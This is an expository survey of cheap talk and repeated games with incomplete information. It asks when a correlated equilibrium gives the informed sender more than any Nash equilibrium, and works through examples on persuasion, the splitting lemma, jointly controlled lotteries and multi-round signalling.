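# Long cheap talk and repeated games with incomplete information: when the best correlated equilibrium pays the informed player more than any Nash equilibrium

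## The players, the information and the two kinds of equilibrium

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, binds nobody and can't be checked by the listener. Typically, the speaker knows something that would help the listener make a decision, as when a job candidate describes her tastes to an employer, and nothing stops the speaker from lying. Much of the economic literature studies a single message followed by a single decision. In long cheap talk, two people talk back and forth for as long as they like before one of them acts. In the closely related theory of repeated games with incomplete information, they play the same game over and over, so early moves can serve as messages.

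How much the informed player gains from all this depends on which kind of equilibrium is considered. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, and any randomising is private. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, the players first receive private signals from an outside source, and these signals may be correlated. The signals sometimes raise the informed player's payoff even though they contain no information about the matter under discussion. The problem is to determine when this happens.

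### The basic decision problem

*Games with incomplete information* (Forges 2019) starts from the basic decision problem, in which the players do not communicate. Chance draws a state $k$ from a finite set $K$ according to a prior $p = (p^k)$ that both players know. The informed player, or sender, learns the state, so each state is also a "type" of sender. The uninformed player, or receiver, does not learn the state and chooses an action $a$ from a finite set. The sender's payoff is then $U^k(a)$ and the receiver's is $V^k(a)$. The sender has no action that affects payoffs. Without communication, the receiver picks an action that maximises his expected payoff, $\sum_k p^k V^k(a)$.

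A small example comes from Tomala's (2021) lecture slides, *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*. In each cell, the sender's payoff comes first.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

With a prior of one half on each state, the receiver expects 0.5 from action 1 and 1.5 from action 2, so he takes action 2. The sender then gets 0 in state 1 and 3 in state 2. If she could tell him the state and he believed her, she would get 1 and 3 instead. She has no reason to lie here because the players want the same thing, but the theory is harder when their interests differ.

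There are two standard ways to let the players communicate. One is to have them talk before the receiver acts. After the sender learns her type, there are $n$ rounds in which both players send messages simultaneously, and then the receiver acts. With $n = 1$ this is the ordinary sender-receiver game. Talk is "long" when nobody fixes $n$ in advance. The receiver's messages matter even though he has nothing to reveal.

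The other way is to repeat the game, under rules that Hart (1982) gives in full in *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. Chance draws the state once, before the first stage, and only the sender learns it. At every stage the two players choose actions simultaneously and then see each other's choices. They earn payoffs at each stage but do not observe them. A receiver who saw his own payoffs could often infer the state, which would remove the problem. Both players care about their long-run average payoffs.

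Averaging makes the payoffs from early stages negligible. If no single-stage payoff exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the first 100 stages contribute at most $100M/T$ in absolute value to the average over $T$ stages, and this bound tends to zero as $T$ grows. A sender can therefore use those stages to spell out a message in actions, and her payoffs during them won't affect her long-run average. In a repeated game of pure information transmission, her actions don't affect payoffs at any stage, so they serve only as messages. This kind of repeated game corresponds most closely to long cheap talk.

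### Nash equilibrium, ex ante and interim payoffs

A strategy for the sender specifies, for each type and each history of the conversation, what she says next, possibly at random. A strategy for the receiver specifies what he says and, at the end, what he does. The pair is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The talking game always has what the literature calls a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to her type and the receiver ignores them and acts as in the basic decision problem. The sender's payoff in her best equilibrium is therefore at least her payoff from babbling.

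In the infinite game, a player's average payoff from a deviation may never settle down. Hart therefore requires the player's average payoff in equilibrium to be at least as high, in the limit, as the highest level to which the average from a deviation keeps returning. He shows that a stricter definition, which also requires the strategies to form an approximate equilibrium of every sufficiently long finite game, gives exactly the same set of payoffs, so these payoffs do not depend on the horizon being infinite.

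The sender's interim payoffs are her expected payoffs after she learns the state, listed by type. Her ex ante payoff is the average of these under the prior, which is what she expects before she learns the state. In Tomala's example, babbling gives her interim payoffs of (0, 3) and an ex ante payoff of 1.5, while truthful talk gives her (1, 3) and 2.

Whether we look at the sender's ex ante payoff or at each type's payoff makes no difference when checking whether something is an equilibrium. As Hart points out, the sender knows her type whenever she moves, so she can choose her best reply separately for each type. A strategy is therefore optimal on average exactly when it is optimal for every type that can occur. But the choice matters a great deal when ranking equilibria. Suppose one equilibrium pays the two types 4 and 0 and another pays them 1 and 2. With equal prior probabilities, the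 first is better ex ante, by 2 to 1.5. If the first type has probability one fifth, the second is better, by 1.8 to 0.8. The second type prefers the second equilibrium whatever the prior. A claim that correlation raises the sender's ex ante payoff is therefore weaker than a claim that it raises every type's payoff.

### Correlated equilibrium and the game of Chicken

The idea of correlated signals is easiest to see where there is no private information at all. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, supposed that players could base their choices on outside events which each of them observes only in part. A correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with those observations added in front. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a retrospective whose full title adds "Back to the roots" to that of Aumann's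 article, set out the simplification that makes the concept usable. However elaborate the outside events, the same outcomes arise from a device that draws a pair of actions from some distribution $\mu$ and privately tells each player his or her own half. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium when obedience is optimal: for each player $i$, each recommendation $r$ and each alternative $d$,

$$\sum_{s} \mu(r,s)\,\bigl[u_i(r,s) - u_i(d,s)\bigr] \;\ge\; 0.$$

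Here $u_i$ is the player's payoff, $s$ ranges over what the other players may be told to do, and the bracket is the player's gain from obeying instead of switching to $d$. These inequalities are linear in $\mu$, so the set of correlated equilibria is a convex polytope, and finding the best one for a linear objective is a linear programme. The Nash equilibria are the correlated equilibria in which the recommendations are statistically independent.

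In the game of Chicken two drivers head towards each other and each may yield or dare.

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria without randomising, in which one player dares and the other yields, and one mixed equilibrium. If the opponent dares with probability $q$, yielding gives a payoff of $6 - 4q$ and daring gives $7 - 7q$. These are equal at $q = 1/3$, so in the mixed equilibrium each player dares with probability 1/3 and gets 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash with probability 1/9.

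Now suppose a device draws (Yield, Yield) with probability 1/2 and each of the two lopsided cells with probability 1/4, and never draws the crash. Each player expects $\tfrac12\cdot 6 + \tfrac14\cdot 2 + \tfrac14\cdot 7 = 5.25$. A player told to dare knows the other has been told to yield, so obeying pays 7 and yielding instead pays 6. A player told to yield assigns probability $\tfrac12 / \tfrac34 = \tfrac23$ to the other having been told to yield too. Obeying then pays $\tfrac23\cdot 6 + \tfrac13\cdot 2 = 14/3$, and daring instead pays $\tfrac23\cdot 7 = 14/3$. These payoffs are equal, so obeying is still optimal.

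The tie results from maximising the joint payoff. Write $x$ for the probability of (Yield, Yield) and $y$ and $z$ for those of the lopsided cells. The obedience conditions for a player told to yield are $x \le 2y$ and $x \le 2z$, which together imply $x \le y + z$ and hence $x \le 1/2$. The joint payoff is 12 in (Yield, Yield) and 9 in the lopsided cells, so the device that maximises it sets $x$ to 1/2. Forges and Ray's general formula for Chicken games gives the same probabilities of a quarter, a quarter and a half.

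People do seem to follow such advice, though not always. Forges and Ray report a Chicken experiment by Duffy and Feltovich in which subjects followed about 75% of recommendations when the device was a correlated equilibrium and 53% when it was not. Later experimenters removed the tie between obeying and disobeying by choosing payoffs that make obeying strictly better.

Whether correlation improves on Nash equilibrium in Chicken depends on whose payoff one maximises. The highest total payoff is 10.5 with the device and 28/3, about 9.33, in a Nash equilibrium. But the row player's own payoff is highest in the Nash equilibrium where Row dares and Column yields. Row gets 7 there, the largest payoff in the table, so no device can improve on it.

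A single player can also do better in a correlated equilibrium than in any Nash equilibrium. Aumann's original example has the same four cells as Chicken, plus a third action for each player. The new action pays 3 against an opponent who dares, so a player who is certain the opponent will dare no longer accepts 2, and the two lopsided equilibria disappear. The game has three Nash equilibria, which pay each player 4, 14/3 and 56/23 respectively. A device that draws the three non-crash cells of Chicken with probability 1/3 each is still a correlated equilibrium and pays each player 5, more than either receives in any Nash equilibrium.

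### What is known when nobody has private information

For a long time, most general results in this area were negative. Aumann observed that correlation cannot raise payoffs in two-person games of pure conflict, and later papers showed the same for standard models of competing firms, where the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, version dated 1 May 2026) gives a simple positive criterion. A Nash equilibrium is extreme if it is a corner of the polytope of correlated equilibria. The paper's main theorem is that a regular Nash equilibrium (roughly, one that survives small changes in the payoffs) is extreme if and only if at most two players randomise.

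Corners matter because a linear objective with a unique maximum attains it at a corner. If an equilibrium is not a corner, another point in the polytope therefore does better on any such objective. When everyone has two actions, a count gives the intuition. If $n$ players all mix, all $2^n$ combinations of actions have positive probability, but a corner of the polytope can put weight on at most $2n + 1$ of them. With two players there are 4 combinations and the limit is 5, so the count does not rule out a corner. With three players there are 8 combinations and the limit is 7, so the equilibrium cannot be a corner. The hard part of the proof deals with players who mix over different numbers of actions.

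Rudov and colleagues also show that in almost all games, if three or more players mix in a Nash equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium has a higher sum of payoffs. If at least $8 + \log_2 n$ of the $n$ players mix, some correlated equilibrium makes every player strictly better off. In a game with a thousand players, eighteen mixing players are enough.

The theorem is of limited use for the problem of long talk because it concerns a given Nash equilibrium, and the improvement may simply be a different Nash equilibrium with less randomising. Showing that correlation beats every Nash equilibrium takes a separate argument. Rudov and colleagues supply one for a class of large symmetric games in which joining an activity is worthwhile only if neither too few nor too many others join. As the population grows, every player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium tends to zero. In their worked example,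 a correlated equilibrium keeps the average payoff at about 0.41. With probability 0.23 everyone is told to stay out, and otherwise a randomly chosen 65% are told to join.

The other limit is that, in two-player games, a corner can be worse for both players than another correlated equilibrium, as the mixed equilibrium of Chicken is worse than the device above. A corner is the unique best equilibrium for some objective, but that objective may not be one the players care about. The mixed equilibrium of Chicken, for example, uniquely maximizes the total probability that both players choose the same action.

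Private information needs a separate theory. The theorem does not apply to a conversation between sender and receiver, even though it has two players, because the equilibria are not regular. Messages do not themselves affect payoffs, so a sender with a spare message can split one message into two synonyms, used in any proportion, which produces a continuum of equilibria.

### The question and its history

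In that theory, the correlation device sends each player a private signal before the conversation starts. The device has no information about the state, and the sender's signal does not depend on her type. The receiver therefore learns nothing about the state from the signals alone, and any benefit must come from how they change the meaning or credibility of what the sender says afterwards.

For fixed payoffs and a fixed prior $p$, let $N(p)$ be the sender's highest ex ante payoff over all Nash equilibria of the long cheap talk game, and let $C(p)$ be her highest ex ante payoff over all correlated equilibria of the same game. If no equilibrium attains the maximum, the value is the least upper bound. Players can disregard the device, so $C(p) \ge N(p)$. The question is for which payoffs and priors the inequality is strict.

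The gap between the sender's best correlated equilibrium payoff and her best Nash payoff depends on how correlated equilibrium is defined. Forges describes several legitimate ways to extend the concept to games with private information. In one, the device knows the true state and can base its recommendations on it. The sender's best payoff then rises to what she would get under persuasion, where she commits in advance to a test of the state and cannot lie. Under that definition, the gap would partly measure the value of verified facts, whereas with a device that does not know the state, it measures the value of correlation.

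The choice of objective matters as much as it did in Chicken. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) compares long talk with talk through a trusted mediator, which Forges proved achieves the same payoffs as correlated signals. The paper proves that when the receiver has only two actions, the mediator cannot raise the best payoff of either player, but can make the payoff of an outsider who cares about the state and the action arbitrarily many times larger.

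The theory began with a series of reports that Aumann and Michael Maschler, partly with Richard Stearns, wrote for the United States disarmament agency between 1966 and 1968. One of their practical concerns was that American forces would reveal what they knew by using it. The 1968 report by all three authors dealt with games in which the players' interests are only partly opposed. It described equilibria in which the informed player sends a signal and both players then settle into a fixed pattern of play. It also found equilibria that need more than one round of signalling, but left open what the full set of equilibria looks like.

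Aumann's article on correlation followed in 1974. Hart (1985), in *Nonzero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, answered the 1968 question by characterising all the Nash equilibria. His result was already circulating in 1981, when Jean-François Mertens suggested to his student Françoise Forges that she do the same for correlated equilibria. The general game looked very difficult, so she began with the case in which the informed player's actions are pure messages. She published her theorem for that case in 1985. A year earlier, as part of the same project, she had published examples of conversations that need many rounds, which she built to show how Nash and correlated equilibrium differ.

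Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, then extended the analysis from repeated games to conversation. They characterised the equilibrium payoffs of every two-person game in which one player is better informed and the players can talk before they act. This determines $N(p)$ in principle, but the characterisation is abstract, and Arieli and colleagues remark that it provides no algorithm for telling whether a mediator would improve on talk, even in special classes of games. Usable conditions have come only with more recent work, such as Corrao and Dai's *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2026), which studies senders who care about the receiver's action but not about the state.

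## What a single message can do

The simplest conversation consists of one message $m$, which the sender picks from a finite list. Her strategy gives the probability $\sigma(m \mid k)$ that type $k$ sends $m$, and the receiver's strategy gives an action, possibly random, for each message. (The counterpart in repeated games is the joint plan, in which the sender's early moves carry the message.)

Kamenica and Lin (2024) note in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that the sender needs no more messages than there are states to get her best equilibrium payoff. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that the receiver can treat an unexpected message as if it were one of the expected ones, so no type gains by sending it.

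### How a message moves the receiver's belief

In equilibrium the receiver knows the sender's strategy, so he can work out how likely each type was to send what he has just heard. The total probability of message $m$ is $\lambda_m = \sum_k p^k \sigma(m \mid k)$. By Bayes's rule, his posterior probability of state $k$ after hearing $m$ is

$$\mu_m^k = \frac{p^k\,\sigma(m \mid k)}{\lambda_m}.$$

If we multiply both sides by $\lambda_m$ and sum over the messages, the right-hand side becomes $p^k$, so the posteriors average to the prior, $\sum_m \lambda_m \mu_m = p$. If one message makes a state look more likely, another must make it look less likely.

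The splitting lemma is the converse. Take any finite set of posteriors $\mu_m$ and weights $\lambda_m$ that average to the prior. Then some type-dependent random choice of message induces exactly those posteriors with exactly those probabilities. To prove it, let type $k$ send $m$ with probability

$$\sigma(m \mid k) = \frac{\lambda_m\,\mu_m^k}{p^k}.$$

For each type, these probabilities add up to 1 because the posteriors average to the prior. Message $m$ then has total probability $\sum_k \lambda_m \mu_m^k = \lambda_m$, and by Bayes's rule the posterior after $m$ is $\mu_m$. Wolitzky notes that the result is usually attributed to Aumann and Maschler.

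Suppose there are two equally likely states and the sender wants the receiver to assign state 1 a probability of either 1/4 or 3/4. The two posteriors must be equally likely, since they have to average to 1/2. By the formula, type 1 then sends the "high" message with probability $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 / \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$, and type 2 sends it with probability 1/4. Otherwise they send the "low" message.

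So the receiver's rationality requires only that his posterior beliefs average to his prior. But the lemma assumes that the sender randomises as the formula prescribes, and in cheap talk she does so only if she cannot gain by deviating.

### The indifference condition

The sender chooses her message after learning her type. If type $k$ sends both $m$ and $m'$ with positive probability, she must get the same expected payoff from both, or she would stop sending the worse one. If she sends $m$ but never $m'$, she must expect at least as much from $m$ as from $m'$. These conditions are demanding because they must hold for each type separately. In the example with posteriors 1/4 and 3/4, each type sends both messages, so both types must be indifferent between them.

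What a message pays depends on how the receiver responds to the belief it leaves him with. Let $A^*(\mu)$ be the set of actions that maximise his expected payoff at belief $\mu$. The payoffs that the sender's types can then receive form the set

$$\mathbf{V}(\mu) = \mathrm{co}\,\bigl\{\,(U^k(a))_{k \in K} : a \in A^*(\mu)\,\bigr\},$$

where "co" stands for the convex hull, that is, all weighted averages. (The bold letter distinguishes this set from the receiver's payoff $V^k(a)$.) Each element is a list with one payoff per type. Where the receiver has a single best action, the set contains a single list. Where he is indifferent between two actions, he may mix them in any proportion, and the set is the line segment between the two lists.

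In the one-message game, a list of interim payoffs $x = (x^k)$ is an equilibrium payoff for the sender if and only if there are posteriors $\mu_m$ averaging to the prior, and a list $x_m$ in each $\mathbf{V}(\mu_m)$, such that $x_m^k = x^k$ whenever $\mu_m^k > 0$ and $x_m^k \le x^k$ otherwise. If no message rules out any type, then $x$ must belong to every $\mathbf{V}(\mu_m)$.

It is rare for every type to be indifferent between two different actions, so the sender's indifference usually has to come from the receiver's mixing. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) gives a simple example. A think tank advises a lawmaker, who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. Exactly one reform is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if its probability of being good is at least 3/4, and at exactly 3/4 he is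 indifferent between passing it and keeping the status quo. Whichever reform is good, the think tank gets 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and 0 from the status quo.

Honest advice can't be an equilibrium here, because the think tank would always recommend reform 2. Suppose it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also one third of the time when it is bad. After that recommendation, the lawmaker believes reform 2 is good with probability exactly $1/(1 + \tfrac13) = \tfrac34$, and he can toss a fair coin between reform 2 and the status quo. This gives the think tank an average payoff of 1. A recommendation of reform 1 reveals that reform 1 is good, so the lawmaker passes it. The think tank's payoff is again 1, so it is willing to randomise.

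The lawmaker's coin makes the advice credible, but it lowers the think tank's expected payoff. If he always passed reform 2 when he was indifferent, the think tank would expect $\tfrac23 \cdot 2 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 = \tfrac53$ instead of 1, but it would no longer be willing to recommend reform 1.

### Persuasion as the upper bound

In persuasion, the sender commits in advance to a test of the state, so she doesn't face the indifference condition. The receiver sees the test's design and its result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whatever the truth.

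Without evidence, the judge acquits. A fully revealing investigation leads to conviction 30% of the time. The best investigation splits the judge's belief into 0 and 1/2, with weights 0.4 and 0.6. By the formula in the splitting lemma, it must point to guilt whenever the defendant is guilty, and with probability $0.6 \cdot 0.5/0.7 = 3/7$ when the defendant is innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, although he knows 70% of defendants are innocent.

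The general solution is geometric. Let $u(\mu)$ be the sender's highest expected payoff at belief $\mu$ when the receiver picks a best action and breaks ties in her favour:

$$u(\mu) = \max_{a \in A^*(\mu)} \sum_k \mu^k U^k(a).$$

The concave envelope of $u$, written $\mathrm{cav}\,u$, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. With two states, it looks like a string stretched tightly over the graph of $u$. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the persuasion value at prior $p$ is $\mathrm{cav}\,u(p)$. For the prosecutor, $u$ is 0 at beliefs below 1/2 and 1 at beliefs from 1/2 up, so the string runs straight from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 1/2. The persuasion value at a prior of 0.3 is therefore 0.6.

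The proof takes two steps, which Wolitzky sets out in a few lines. No test can do better, because for any posteriors that average to $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}[u(\mu)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cav}\,u(\mu)] \;\le\; \mathrm{cav}\,u(p).$$

The first inequality holds because the envelope is never below $u$, and the second because the envelope is concave. The envelope's value at $p$ is an average of values of $u$ at posteriors that average to $p$. By the splitting lemma, some test induces these posteriors, so that test reaches the bound.

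The same inequalities limit the sender in every other arrangement, as Kamenica and Lin point out. Whatever happens before the receiver acts, he acts on some information, which may include several rounds of messages and a private signal from a correlation device. That information leaves him with a posterior, his posteriors average to the prior, and he chooses a best action at each. The sender therefore can't expect more than $\mathrm{cav}\,u(p)$. For the best Nash payoff $N(p)$ and the best correlated payoff $C(p)$ this gives

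$$N(p) \le C(p) \le \mathrm{cav}\,u(p).$$

If a single message achieves the persuasion value, then $N(p) = C(p)$ and correlation cannot raise the sender's best ex ante payoff. The converse is false, because $N$ and $C$ can also be equal well below the persuasion value. In the prosecutor example, a mediator could ask her whether the defendant is guilty and then recommend a verdict. She will give whichever answer makes conviction more likely, so honesty is optimal only if both answers lead to conviction equally often. The recommendation then carries no information, and the judge acquits. Her payoff from talk is therefore 0 with or without a mediator, compared with 0.6 from persuasion.

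The bound is also much easier to calculate than the payoff from cheap talk. Finding the best test is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. For cheap talk, Kamenica and Lin cite a 2023 result by Babichenko and colleagues that even deciding whether the sender can do strictly better than babbling is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method.

### An example in which one message is enough

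Forges gives an example with two states and four actions in which the sender does reach the bound. The sender's payoff again comes first.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 0 | −1, 3 | 1, 4 | 0, 5 |
| State 2 | 0, 5 | 1, 4 | −1, 3 | 2, 0 |

The receiver wants action 4 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2, and he hedges with action 2 or 3 when he is unsure. Each type of sender would like him to be certain of the wrong state, because a type gets 2 if he mistakes it for the other and 0 if he knows the truth. There is therefore no equilibrium in which the message fully reveals the state.

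Let $\mu$ be the probability that the receiver assigns to state 1. His expected payoffs from the four actions are $5(1-\mu)$, $4-\mu$, $3+\mu$ and $5\mu$, so his best action changes at $\mu = 1/4$, $1/2$ and $3/4$.

| Belief $\mu$ in state 1 | Receiver's best action | Payoffs of sender types 1 and 2 | Sender's expected payoff $u(\mu)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | Action 1 | (2, 0) | $2\mu$ |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | Action 2 | (−1, 1) | $1 - 2\mu$ |
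| 1/2 to 3/4 | Action 3 | (1, −1) | $2\mu - 1$ |
| 3/4 to 1 | Action 4 | (0, 2) | $2(1-\mu)$ |

The graph of $u$ is shaped like the letter M. It rises from 0 at $\mu = 0$ to 1/2 at $\mu = 1/4$, falls to 0 at $\mu = 1/2$, rises again to 1/2 at $\mu = 3/4$ and falls to 0 at $\mu = 1$. The concave envelope joins the two peaks with a flat line, so it equals 1/2 everywhere between 1/4 and 3/4.

At a prior of 1/2, the sender gets 0 on average if she says nothing, because the receiver is indifferent between actions 2 and 3 and any mix of them gives her that payoff. With persuasion, she would get 1/2 by using a test that moves his belief to either 1/4 or 3/4.

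Can she achieve the same split without a test? The two types would use the high and low messages with the odds calculated earlier, and both would have to be indifferent between the messages. Suppose the receiver responds to the low message, which leaves him at $\mu = 1/4$, with action 1 with probability $q$ and action 2 otherwise. Suppose he responds to the high message with action 4 with probability $r$ and action 3 otherwise. The sender's two types then receive

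- $3q - 1$ and $1 - q$ from the low message,
- $1 - r$ and $3r - 1$ from the high message.

Type 1 is indifferent if $3q - 1 = 1 - r$, and type 2 if $1 - q = 3r - 1$. The only solution is $q = r = 1/2$. If the receiver tosses a fair coin after each message, both types get 1/2 whichever message they send. He is willing to toss the coin because his belief is at a cut-off after each message. His own expected payoff also rises, from 3.5 under silence to 3.75.

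The sender's ex ante payoff is therefore 1/2, which equals the persuasion value. No correlated equilibrium can give her more than that value, so $N(\tfrac12) = C(\tfrac12) = \tfrac12$, and a correlation device cannot raise her ex ante payoff. The same is true at every other prior. Between 1/4 and 3/4, she can induce the same two posteriors with different probabilities, and outside that range she gets $\mathrm{cav}\,u(p)$ by staying silent.

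The message is not necessarily best for each type separately. At a prior of 1/2, the receiver takes action 3 in one babbling equilibrium, which gives type 1 a payoff of 1 and type 2 a payoff of −1.

### Why the example is exceptional

The receiver's coin flips don't lower the sender's average payoff here, whereas the lawmaker's coin flip lowered the think tank's considerably. At $\mu = 1/4$, action 1 pays her $\tfrac14 \cdot 2 = \tfrac12$ on average and action 2 pays her $-\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 = \tfrac12$. The receiver can therefore mix to make both types indifferent, which shifts payoff from one type to the other without changing the average. On the graph, $u$ has no jump at the cut-offs, which Forges calls "a bit peculiar". Kamenica and Lin cite a 2020 result by Lipnowski that, with finitely many states and actions, cheap talk always attains the persuasion value when $u$ is continuous. They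 add that the payoffs for which this holds have measure zero among all possible payoffs.

Their own main theorem covers nearly all the remaining cases. Apart from a negligible set of payoffs, the sender can match the persuasion value with a single message if and only if some optimal test does not randomise, meaning that each state always leads to the same result. To see why such a test makes honest talk possible, suppose that in some state the sender would prefer the action that follows a different result. Typically the receiver strictly prefers his action after each result, so a small change in his belief would not alter it. The sender could then gain by redesigning the test to give that other result occasionally in that state. Since the test was already optimal, no such state exists, and she has no reason to lie when she merely talks.

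In Forges's example at a prior of 1/2, the only tests without randomising are full revelation and no information, and both give a payoff of 0. The optimal test randomises, so the result depends on an exact tie in the payoffs. If the sender's payoff from action 1 in state 1 were 2.1 instead of 2, the persuasion value would rise to $\tfrac12(0.525 + 0.5) = 0.5125$. In the best one-message equilibrium, the receiver would have to change his probabilities to $q = 40/83$ and $r = 42/83$ to keep both types indifferent, and the sender's expected payoff would be $42/83$, or about 0.506. She couldn't get the full 0.5125, because the receiver would have to take action 1 every time he heard the low message, and type 1 would then never send the high one.

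Kamenica and Lin also calculate how often a single cheap-talk message can give the sender her persuasion value. If the receiver has $n$ actions and the players' payoffs are drawn uniformly at random, the probability is at least $1/n^n$. It converges to $1/n^n$ as the number of states grows, which is 1/4 with two actions and 1/256 with four. When there are many states, almost all of these are cases in which the receiver is willing to take the sender's favourite action in every state once she has told him which it is. When a single message falls short of the persuasion value, that value alone does not determine whether longer talk or correlated signals could raise her payoff.

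## Why a long conversation can achieve more than one message

With a single message, the receiver can usually keep the sender's types indifferent only by mixing between actions he finds equally good. In a longer conversation, the players can also randomise over how it continues, which can equalise the sender's payoffs at other beliefs.

### A coin toss that neither player controls

Suppose the players want a coin toss to decide whether they stop talking or carry on, but they disagree about which is better. Neither would trust the other to toss the coin in private. In their 1968 report, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns solved this with the jointly controlled lottery. Each player chooses message a or b with equal probability, and they announce their choices at the same time. The result is heads if the messages match and tails if they differ.

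| | Receiver announces a | Receiver announces b |
|---|---|---|
| Sender announces a | Heads | Tails |
| Sender announces b | Tails | Heads |

If the sender announces a with probability $s$ and the receiver follows the rule, the probability of heads is

$$\tfrac12 s + \tfrac12(1-s) = \tfrac12.$$

She therefore can't change the odds, even if she lets $s$ depend on her type, and neither can the receiver. The sender's message is unrelated to her type in equilibrium, so the receiver learns nothing about the state. The announcements must be simultaneous, because a player who spoke second could pick the result. As Forges notes, Aumann and Hart stress that this kind of conversation is not "polite talk".

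The players can produce other odds with only a little more work. To draw one of three equally likely results, each player can announce 0, 1 or 2, and the result is the remainder when they divide the sum by 3. If each player has only two messages, they can toss the joint coin twice, assign three of the four possible sequences to the three results and start again if the fourth comes up.

A lottery just before the receiver acts adds nothing, because he can randomise between his best actions himself. A lottery becomes useful when more talk may follow it.

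### Signal, lottery, signal

The game below is from *Long Persuasion Games* (Forges and Koessler, 2006), with two of the sender's payoffs lowered. The two states are equally likely, and the sender's payoff is listed first.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 4 | 0, 7 | 4, 9 | 2, 10 |
| State 2 | 1, 10 | 3, 9 | 0, 7 | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

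As the receiver's belief in state 1 rises from 0 to 1, his best action moves from action 1 to action 5, with changes at 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. If nobody talks, he takes action 3 and the sender gets 0. Both types of sender want him to lean moderately towards one state, because he then takes action 2 or action 4.

A single message can't fully exploit this. Suppose the sender's message moves the receiver's belief to either 1/4 or 3/4, so he takes action 2 or action 4. Action 2 gives both sender types a payoff of 3, while action 4 gives the first type 4 and the second type 5. Both types would therefore always send the message that leads to action 4, so it would carry no information.

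The condition in the previous section gives us all the one-message equilibria. The sender's payoff list must be available at some belief no higher than 1/2 and at some belief no lower than 1/2. Apart from babbling, this leaves six lists: (0.8, 1), (2, 1), (2.4, 1), (2, 2), (2, 7/3) and (12/7, 15/7). The best on average is (2, 7/3). In that equilibrium, type 1 identifies herself three quarters of the time. Otherwise the receiver's belief falls to 1/5, and he takes action 2 with probability 2/3 and action 1 with probability 1/3. Across all the one-message equilibria, type 1 never gets more than 2.4 and type 2 never gets more than 7/3.

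With three rounds of talk, both types can get 3:

1. The sender announces a with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2, and otherwise announces b. After b, the receiver's belief in state 1 is 1/4. He takes action 2, which pays both types 3.
2. After a, his belief is 3/4, and the players toss the joint coin. On heads, they stop talking and he takes action 4, which pays (4, 5).
3. On tails, the sender reveals the state, and he takes action 5 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2. The types get 2 and 1.

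Before the coin lands, the two types expect $\tfrac12(4, 5) + \tfrac12(2, 1) = (3, 3)$, which is what they get from message b, so they are willing to randomise in the first round. Honesty is also optimal in the last round, because a type that lied there would get 0.

The possibility of full disclosure makes message a less attractive, by just enough to keep it credible. Neither player could be trusted to toss the coin privately and report the result. With a belief of 3/4, the receiver expects 7.75 from action 4 and 10 from learning the state, so he would always report tails. The sender prefers heads whichever type she is, so she would always report heads.

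In the 1968 examples that needed two rounds of signalling, the informed player's actions also affected payoffs. Forges obtained the same effect from talk alone in an example published in 1984. In that example, a conversation with a signal, a lottery and another signal gives every type of sender more than she can get in any one-message equilibrium.

### The path of beliefs and payoffs

In the three-round example, each step changes either the receiver's belief or the payoff that each type can expect, but never both. The belief changes when the sender signals, and the expected payoffs change when the players hold a lottery.

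| Stage | Belief in state 1 | Expected payoffs of types 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any talk | 1/2 | (3, 3) |
| After message b | 1/4 | (3, 3) |
| After message a | 3/4 | (3, 3) |
| After a and heads | 3/4 | (4, 5) |
| After a and tails | 3/4 | (2, 1) |
| After the final signal | 0 or 1 | (2, 1) |

A dimartingale is a random path with this property. Let $p_t$ be the receiver's belief after $t$ steps, $x_t$ the list of payoffs that the sender's types can expect from then on, and $\beta_t$ the receiver's expected payoff. The path is a martingale, which means that its expected next value always equals its current value:

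$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_{t+1}, x_{t+1}, \beta_{t+1}) \mid \text{history up to } t\bigr] = (p_t, x_t, \beta_t).$$

In addition, at each step either $p_{t+1} = p_t$ or $x_{t+1} = x_t$. The receiver's payoff $\beta_t$ may change at any step.

Hart's theorem on repeated games and Aumann and Hart's theorem on long cheap talk both use these paths. Aumann and Hart assume finitely many states and actions. They let both players take actions that affect payoffs, so their theorem covers more than sender-receiver games. Amitai (1996), in *Cheap-Talk with Incomplete Information on Both Sides*, notes that the set of equilibrium payoffs doesn't depend on how many messages are available in each round, as long as there are at least two.

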